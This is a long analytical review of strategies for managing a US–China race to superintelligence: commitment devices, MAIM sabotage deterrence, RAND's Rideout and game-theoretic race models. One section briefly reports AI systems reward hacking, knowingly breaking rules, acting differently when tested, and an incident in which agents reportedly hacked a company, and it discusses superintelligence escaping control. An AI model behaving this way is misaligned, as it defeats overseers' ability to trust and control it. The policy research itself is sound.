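Suppose domination is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 4 if a frightened rival attacked. A restrained leader would pay up to 4 in advance to prevent the attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 14, because it would avoid the loss of 4 and later gain 10. Payment therefore does not show that a leader is restrained. It also doesn't affect what the leader does later, because the money is gone either way. A penalty of 12 for breaking a promise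 not to dominate would stop even the aggressive leader, but a penalty of 3 would not.

Damage to reputation is probably too small a penalty. Voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an enemy and won, and a dominant state would care less about what others thought of it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest giving another party control of something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States tried to crush a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. A bigger problem is that AI could make the United States so rich that it would hardly miss the chips.

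A foreclosure guarantee might use weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have reasons to trick the sensors that detect attacks, and rivals would need proof that America had no unrestricted weapons in reserve. A limit on where a missile can fly would be simpler and less vulnerable to deception. American developers could also train their AI to refuse to help conquer other countries, but nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. Even an AI that did refuse reliably might help build a successor without the restriction.

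Other measures need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and close the exemptions that let him keep covert operations from most of its members. The wording would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick attack by automated weapons.

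Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and that America wants to use it to destroy other states. But they think a real rival would be uncertain. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it in this way. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it have come true. It would then put its risk of being destroyed at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If it would attack only when the risk exceeded 10 per cent, America could prevent war by persuading it that the last chance was 30 per cent, which would lower the overall risk to 7.5 per cent. The promise might not have to last for ever, since the rival might expect to catch up.

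This is a good reason for a leader to try restraint, but calls for unchallenged dominance are likely to make a rival think the danger is greater. Restraint would also limit how far America could use its lead to enforce safety rules, which Aschenbrenner wants it to do. Some enforcement would still be possible, because the promise rules out only threats to another state's survival and allows milder pressure.

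### The danger at home

A monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone seize power in the leading country. Aschenbrenner's description of a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would apply equally to an elected president who refused to leave office. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that anyone with this power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the constitution. But constitutional limits work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and obedient machines would remove that protection.

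The changes that Patell and Guest propose would help a little, since Congress would learn more about secret weapons and covert operations. But the changes are meant to reassure foreign governments and mostly concern force used abroad. Patell and Guest also warn that a method for locking in an AI's principles could be used to lock in malicious ones. So allies who had accepted American dominance because America was a democracy would have little protection if it stopped being one.

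## The view that deterrence can keep rivals safe

A state that cannot trust its rival's promises might still be safe if it could stop the rival's AI project or survive whatever the project produced. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would leave their AI projects open to attack, so that no state could race ahead safely. AGI Rideout, a strategy from the RAND Corporation, would instead protect AI projects and armed forces so well that a rival would gain little by attacking.

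### What MAIM threatens, and when

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, because the rival might gain a decisive advantage if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect powerful states to sabotage such a project before its builders can finish it.

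The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing all the work of designing their successors. He expects a recursion to take months, which would give a rival time to notice and disrupt it.

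States would watch each other's projects through espionage. If they saw a dangerous one, they would respond in steps, giving the other side a chance to back down after each:

- covert sabotage, for example to spoil the training of a new model
- open cyberattacks
- physical attacks on data centres and their power supply
- wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

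Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds more extreme steps. A state could assassinate leading researchers, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country with its electromagnetic pulse. Delaney thinks states are much less likely to take these steps than the mild ones.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja now say they meant the comparison mainly as a teaching aid. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before its rival becomes too powerful. They compare this threat to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear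 weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can build something more reliable.

### Red lines and detection

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In practice, MAIM has four main needs:

- a red line that both sides recognise and that a rival must cross to reach superintelligence
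- a way to detect the crossing in time
- sabotage that does enough harm to outweigh what the rival hopes to gain
- a limit on the rival's retaliation, so that the threat to sabotage is believable

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no such line. A state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, is a very late place to draw the line, since the same systems that do ordinary programming could do that research. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after training it.

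Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has brought down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what a pilot must do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague.

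These examples involve hostile acts that a government can easily choose not to commit. Companies do AI research every day for profit, so a vague line would have to make them stop work already in progress. Abecassis therefore prefers an earlier line, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). Outsiders can monitor these more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. The drawback is that everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

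Even a clear red line is useless if a rival learns too late that it has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks the recursion could plausibly go too fast for anyone to respond. Delaney points out that if progress is slow, the leader might never get far enough ahead to frighten its rival into sabotage. MAIM works best if progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to interrupt it. China could also follow American research closely and still misjudge it. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

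Abecassis's guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), also discusses the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress, and argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate it. Future developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but he calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

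Poor information could also make MAIM dangerous. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) considered what would happen if neither side could tell when the other had become a threat. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

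Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. The fear would exist without MAIM, but MAIM encourages governments to prepare attacks in advance, so they could act on a mistake more quickly. Much then depends on whether governments would start with small acts of sabotage and wait for a response.

### Would the sabotage work?

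Hendrycks and Khoja consider current AI projects easy targets. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive. Delaney adds that a state could plant malicious code in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces.

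Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary more than centrifuges and belong to many operators, who could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but even unrestricted cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development. He admits the sample is small.

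Bombing would do more damage to each site, but a state would have to hit many sites. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacks on data centres in the Iran war show that they are vulnerable, but hitting a few would fall far short of stopping a superpower's AI programme.

AI projects may also become harder to target. A reader who replied to Delaney's review calculated that if developers kept making training about three times more efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could easily hide a project of that size.

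Sabotage might have to be very reliable to deter anyone. Suppose a state would gain 10 by reaching superintelligence first, lose 2 if saboteurs stopped it, and get nothing if it gave up the race. If sabotage works with probability *q*, the average payoff from racing is 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, which is positive until *q* reaches about 0.83. A state that cares only about its average payoff would therefore race unless sabotage worked at least five times in six.

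Rehman and colleagues make a more damaging point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its own AI programme loses roughly what sabotage would have destroyed. The penalty of 2 then shrinks towards zero, and racing is worthwhile if there is any chance of success. Threatening to destroy other things as well would raise the penalty but also bring the two countries closer to war.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods than a recursion. If it ignored every warning, other states would learn how aggressive it was. They don't believe a government facing the response they describe would race regardless of the consequences. Abecassis partly agrees that leaders may be cautious. A government might refuse a gamble that looked good on average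 if the likely result was losing a huge investment or starting a war. But he thinks fear of a rival could just as easily make leaders reckless.

### Would the victim hit back?

Sabotage could itself provoke a war, so the victim may be able to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's power grid example. If vague nuclear threats have protected the grid, they could protect data centres too, and China might not dare to carry out the attacks that MAIM requires.

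A missile attack would be riskier still. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's longest-range missiles carried conventional or nuclear warheads. American leaders might therefore mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

Supporters of MAIM could try to keep the mild forms of sabotage effective, so that nobody needs the severe ones. According to Delaney, it would help if companies built data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and if governments chose not to give them the highest level of cybersecurity. This would be difficult to balance, since security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival superpower to breach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist everything short of missiles, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile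 strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits a bid for total dominance better than an attempt to stop one. Today, most people would consider training a model normal and bombing a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

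Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

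These are one person's judgements, and they do not show how long an uneasy peace would last. The reader who replied to Delaney expected years of low-level cyberattacks that would delay superintelligence slightly without persuading either side to slow down. Abecassis saw much the same in his war games. The evidence so far supports this outcome more than it supports a stable balance.

### AGI Rideout

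Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, has since helped design an alternative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race in which each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to get through this period safely whatever course AI takes.

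The government's two main tasks would be to make the country's AI industry more resilient, so that an attack could not easily disrupt American progress, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which may improve rapidly. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow AI down.

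Mazarr, who also prefers protection to sabotage, describes how a country could make its AI harder to disable. It could hide or disperse facilities, reinforce them against attack, actively defend them and keep spare capacity. Several of these measures would undermine MAIM, because a rival cannot threaten to sabotage a project that it cannot find or damage.

In the earlier example, the two strategies require very different chances that an attack would succeed. Suppose that a rival would gain 10 by stopping the race leader's project and would lose 3 from any attack, including through expected retaliation. It would gain by attacking if the chance of success were above 0.3. Rideout therefore works if protection keeps the chance below 0.3, while MAIM works only if the chance is above 0.83. Between those values, the leader will race and the rival will attack. The numbers are invented, but they suggest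 that a poorly protected project could be safer than a moderately protected one, since its owner might not dare to race.

A government that chose Rideout would have to pass through this middle range while it built its defences. Its rival would see the chance of a successful attack falling and might prefer to attack early. Fearon described the same reason for preventive war, although here the growing strength is purely defensive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

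The military half of Rideout could reduce this danger. A rival sabotages an AI project because it fears the weapons the project might produce, so it would have less need to attack if it could counter them. Both sides would need such defences, however, and the defences would have to improve as fast as the weapons. Most importantly, each side's second-strike forces would have to survive.

Rideout does little to reduce the danger that developers will lose control of AI. It does not slow the race, so developers get no extra time to make their systems safe. It could also make other states less able to help in an emergency, because a project that can survive sabotage is harder for outsiders to shut down. MAIM is at least meant to let other states intervene.

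### Restraint as well as resilience

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, appeared in a newsletter of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Under it, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. They would use new AI capabilities with restraint and cooperate against threats that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather more intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind.

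Resilience is the most important part of the plan, and it goes well beyond data centres. Mazarr wants much stronger cybersecurity, better protection for essential services, training for the public, and preparations to keep society running during a disruption. He also includes work on controlling AI. Many of the dangers he has in mind would come from terrorists or accidents, which threatening a foreign government could not prevent.

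He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which made attacking first pointless, because it would make such attacks a normal part of the relationship between rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept this description, since they say openly that MAIM depends on acting first, but they think AI leaves states no better choice.

Much of this dispute is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances that reach some fields years before others, so no single moment would give one country power over all the others. He reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect such a moment at present. But he accepts that their calm could end if a clear threshold appeared, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would be such a threshold.

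Two parts of the plan also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI while hiding parts of its own. If China also hid parts of its AI, each country would know less about the other and would have more reason to fear the worst. The plan would be safer if governments protected their data centres without concealing what went on inside them.

### How much hostility each proposal allows

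MAIM assumes almost complete distrust between rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that introduced the strategy, Hendrycks writes that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. If MAIM worked, it would therefore refute the claim that states must fight less before they can manage AI, but it has not yet done so because of its problems with detection and retaliation.

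Even then, the main AI powers would have to avoid war with each other. A threat to destroy data centres only deters a government that can keep them safe by holding back its AI development. During a war over Taiwan, China might attack American data centres anyway, and Delaney thinks fighting there would make sabotage on American soil seem less extreme. MAIM would probably not survive such a war, though it could survive wars elsewhere. Its more stable versions would also need regular talks about red lines and some form of inspection, which are easier to arrange when relations are less hostile.

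Rideout requires the least cooperation from a rival. The United States could start to protect itself without a treaty, an inspection or goodwill from Beijing, even if relations became much worse. But the strategy deals with attacks and military surprise and does not address careless development, so at most it would show that hostile states can manage part of the danger from AI.

Mazarr's plan depends more on how states treat each other. He admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he adds resilience. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja rule out trust without considering that a state could deliberately build it through restraint. On this view, less hostility would make AI easier to manage, but states could begin while still rivals.

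Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to cooperate eventually, though they expect states to do so out of fear. They doubt that wary governments would accept a halt to AI development without a way to detect and stop cheating. They think the ability to sabotage a rival's project could provide the enforcement an agreement needs.

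## The view that armed rivals can agree on limits

Supporters of negotiated limits think that the United States and China, though rivals, have a common interest in avoiding an AI disaster that would strike them both. In their view, the two governments could stay armed and continue their dispute over Taiwan but still agree not to race to superintelligence, because each would expect an unrestrained race to leave it worse off. Such an agreement would rely on each state's fear of the race itself, rather than on the fear of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

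### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues warn that a state racing to superintelligence could fall behind its rival, set off a war or lose control of the AI.

At most one state can win a race to develop advanced AI, and the winner may not be the state that started it. If the United States starts a race, China could feel compelled to join, which might create the competitor that Washington fears. A race would also add to the uncertainty about relative strength that can lead to war. A nuclear power that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

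The danger of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Some knowingly break rules to do so. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Frontier systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, for example by using up resources they need.

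These dangers do not all favour restraint. A government that fears falling behind may go faster, and it has a good reason to hold back only if its rival does too. The danger of war is similar, because a state that stays out of the race avoids provoking an attack now but may face a much stronger enemy later. Loss of control is different because an escaped superintelligence would threaten every country, whichever one built it. The case for limits therefore depends mostly on this danger, and experts disagree about how large it is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

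### How rivalry reduces care

Building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race rewards developers who take less care. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for the alignment problem and to draw money and researchers away from it. Governments would also become more secretive, making it harder for scientists to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Even a careful government might give in to this pressure. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

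*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between care and speed mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

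A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity as how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it takes the "Better dead than Red" view that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

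Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 1, its rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.8. The rival would then expect a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 1 − *e* if it let the leader win, so it would choose the lower safety level if *e* were greater than 0.2.

The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level, *s*, until the rival has nothing to gain. The rival can expect about *s* − 0.2 from winning and (1 − *e*)*s* from losing. The two are equal when *s* = 0.2/*e*, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

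| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Extra teams can make the race more dangerous because the best team is likely to have a smaller lead. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

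They also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This seems to count against the openness that Kreps recommends. However, the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time and reach the opposite conclusion. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. States can also adjust their AI programmes over months and years, so this model seems closer to their situation.

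Less hostility between states reduces the danger from AI, but it is not a precondition for safety. In the example, the leading team could be completely safe as long as enmity was no greater than its lead. A close race between bitter enemies was very dangerous, though, and a war between the United States and China would probably make each more willing to gamble. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names "enough stability among competing actors" as a prerequisite for benefiting from AI, which is less than peace.

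### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence should lead anyone who holds both to oppose the race. The beliefs are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

If both beliefs are true, an American project might provoke a Chinese attack. The United States could escape this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman reject them all:

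- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race.
- The United States might hide its project, but China could probably detect it from its data centres, energy use and researchers.
- China might be confident enough of winning not to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. It could stop China from stealing the results and ending the United States' lead, but China would then have more reason to attack.

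Anyone who believes that AI could give one state a decisive advantage also has more reason to fear losing control of it. An AI that could defeat every army could overwhelm the country that built it. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of other states, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman also share the worry that whoever controlled such an AI could end democracy at home.

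The argument about how much harm a loss of control would do is strong, because it follows almost directly from the belief in decisive advantage. The one about how likely a loss of control is depends on more assumptions. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability, and a supporter of racing could accept all their reasoning and still put it at 1 per cent. It is also uncertain whether China would dare to attack another nuclear power.

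Katzke and Futerman give an example in which their own assumptions lead a state to build superintelligence. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10 per cent risk, even though this endangers all of humanity.

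The choice changes if the other dangers are large enough. If finishing the project also carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. That leaves a risk of 23.5 per cent, so holding back is now safer. The United States would also hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent. Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends on how the dangers of going ahead compare with the danger that the rival will do so.

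The argument also applies only to a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could seek a general technological advantage over China without such a race. A government that wanted better drones and a stronger computer industry could agree with them and change its policies very little.

### When mutual restraint is stable

Supporters of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

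Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how either description could be right. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and wins a prize *A*. The other gets *B*, since it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the slower country’s chance of winning is *x*, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose *c* because of the danger this creates.

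Let the prizes be 10 and 2, and let a country that holds back alone have a 25 per cent chance of winning. If the shared cost of racing is 1, the average payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

| Shared cost of 1 | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 5, though they could have had 6. The result changes if the shared cost is 3:

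| Shared cost of 3 | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now neither country wants to race if the other holds back, because racing would get it 5 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is stable. A mutual race is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would get 1 instead of 3. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

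Restraint can last if the shared cost exceeds a country's gain from racing, not counting the danger. This gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 0.25 × 8 = 2 in the example. If the shared cost is below 2, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

The greater the common danger, the less two countries have to trust each other to hold back. In the same example, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is holding back is greater than the gain divided by the shared cost. With a gain of 2 and a shared cost of 3, that chance must be above about 67 per cent. With a shared cost of 20, it only has to be above 10 per cent.

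Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back then makes sense if a state thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. But this figure depends on their assumption that winning alone is almost worthless. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to think the chance was above 50 per cent.

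### What the simple games leave out

The RAND model assumes that one racing country creates all the danger and a second adds none. A country whose rival is already racing therefore gains no safety by stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar but more pessimistic conclusion, that states may race however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that each racing country reduced both countries' payoffs by 3. If China raced, the United States would get 4 − 3 = 1 by holding back and 6 − 6 = 0 by racing. It would also do better to hold back if China did. The result therefore depends on how much one country's caution reduces the danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

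They also assume that both governments see the same dangers and rewards. If Washington thought the shared cost was 1 and Beijing thought it was 3, the United States would race regardless, and China would expect this and race too. An agreement therefore requires each government to believe in the danger and to know that the other does. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, so the first table may be closer to how Washington now sees the race.

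A race also takes years, so states can respond to each other. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI might or might not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress while they wait. They can agree to go slowly and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. This threat can keep both to the agreement if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if going slowly together is more profitable until then than racing together. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. States would therefore do better to agree early, and they would need some way to detect cheating.

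Repeated dealings do not always help rivals cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single-round game in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds makes the competition worse, as does adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

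Fudenberg and Koh's results are more encouraging, at least if the danger is great. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the most capable AI moves further ahead of that knowledge. The firms earn more as their AI improves and less as their rival's does. They race if the risk is low, and might race or keep pace with safety knowledge if it is moderate. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would rather pause than endanger its future profits.

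Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a firm that falls behind loses only profits, whereas a state might fear for its survival. That fear would make racing more attractive, so states would probably need to see a greater common danger than firms would before holding back.

### If one state is less cautious

A limit is of little use if the state that ignores it reaches superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If several actors disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. They cite a count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, including several whose developers dismissed concerns about safety.

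Most of these projects could not build superintelligence soon. Katzke and Futerman expect the first attempt to need resources that only a few wealthy states have, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover much of the danger at first. A state could also pause without giving up the race for good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has paused can restart at any time, so its risk is falling behind before it notices that its rival is cheating. This reply is weaker if an intelligence explosion could produce a decisive lead within months.

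Warnings about a shared disaster would not restrain governments that don't believe in the danger, as some may not, but these governments might still accept limits in return for a share of the benefits. *IAEA Solution* (2022) studies agreements in which the leader shares some of its technology and the others give up the most dangerous research. Such agreements can work under some conditions even if states cannot verify compliance, though in some cases the gap between leader and follower must be neither too small nor too large.

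Sharing might work because it would reduce the gain from racing, as RAND's numbers illustrate. In the first table, the country that came second got a prize of 2. If the winner shared enough to raise this to 7, the gain from racing would fall from 2 to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. This is less than the shared cost of 1, so mutual restraint would become stable even though the danger had not changed. However, the follower would have to believe that the winner would still share after winning, which is another case of the commitment problem.

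### If better algorithms make AI cheap

Any limit that depends on large data centres will become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Rendall and colleagues think developers will probably be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run. Katzke and Futerman also concede that cheaper training would make control harder.

Cheap training would help a government cheat and would also bring in new competitors, including some that had never joined the agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams tend to shrink the leader's advantage, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken. A treaty between two superpowers could therefore fail even if both kept to it.

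A limit that eventually became impossible to enforce could still be worth having if it delayed superintelligence by, say, five years and researchers used that time to learn how to control it. A delay without that research would achieve much less, because the same race would resume with more competitors. Rendall and colleagues think it may be more realistic to influence which kinds of AI people develop than to restrict how capable AI becomes. For example, developers could favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers, although nobody yet knows how far this can work.

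### Cooperation on safety alone

Joint safety research requires the least of rival governments, because they could share methods for controlling AI without agreeing to limit it, admitting inspectors or making peace. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains if the other knows how to prevent that. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons aimed at each other, but the United States still shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use those weapons without authorisation.

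Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because it would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step. A state could also start alone by publishing its results. If it solved the alignment problem, it could help everyone by sharing the solution. Sharing would also signal that it did not want a race.

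The models differ on how progress in safety would affect the race. In RAND's example, safety research that cut the shared cost from 3 to 1 would turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries might start racing because racing had become safer. Each would then get 5, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint but more than the 3 from the more dangerous race. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely, since firms that keep pace with safety can then advance more quickly. However, even very fast progress does not rule out a race in their model.

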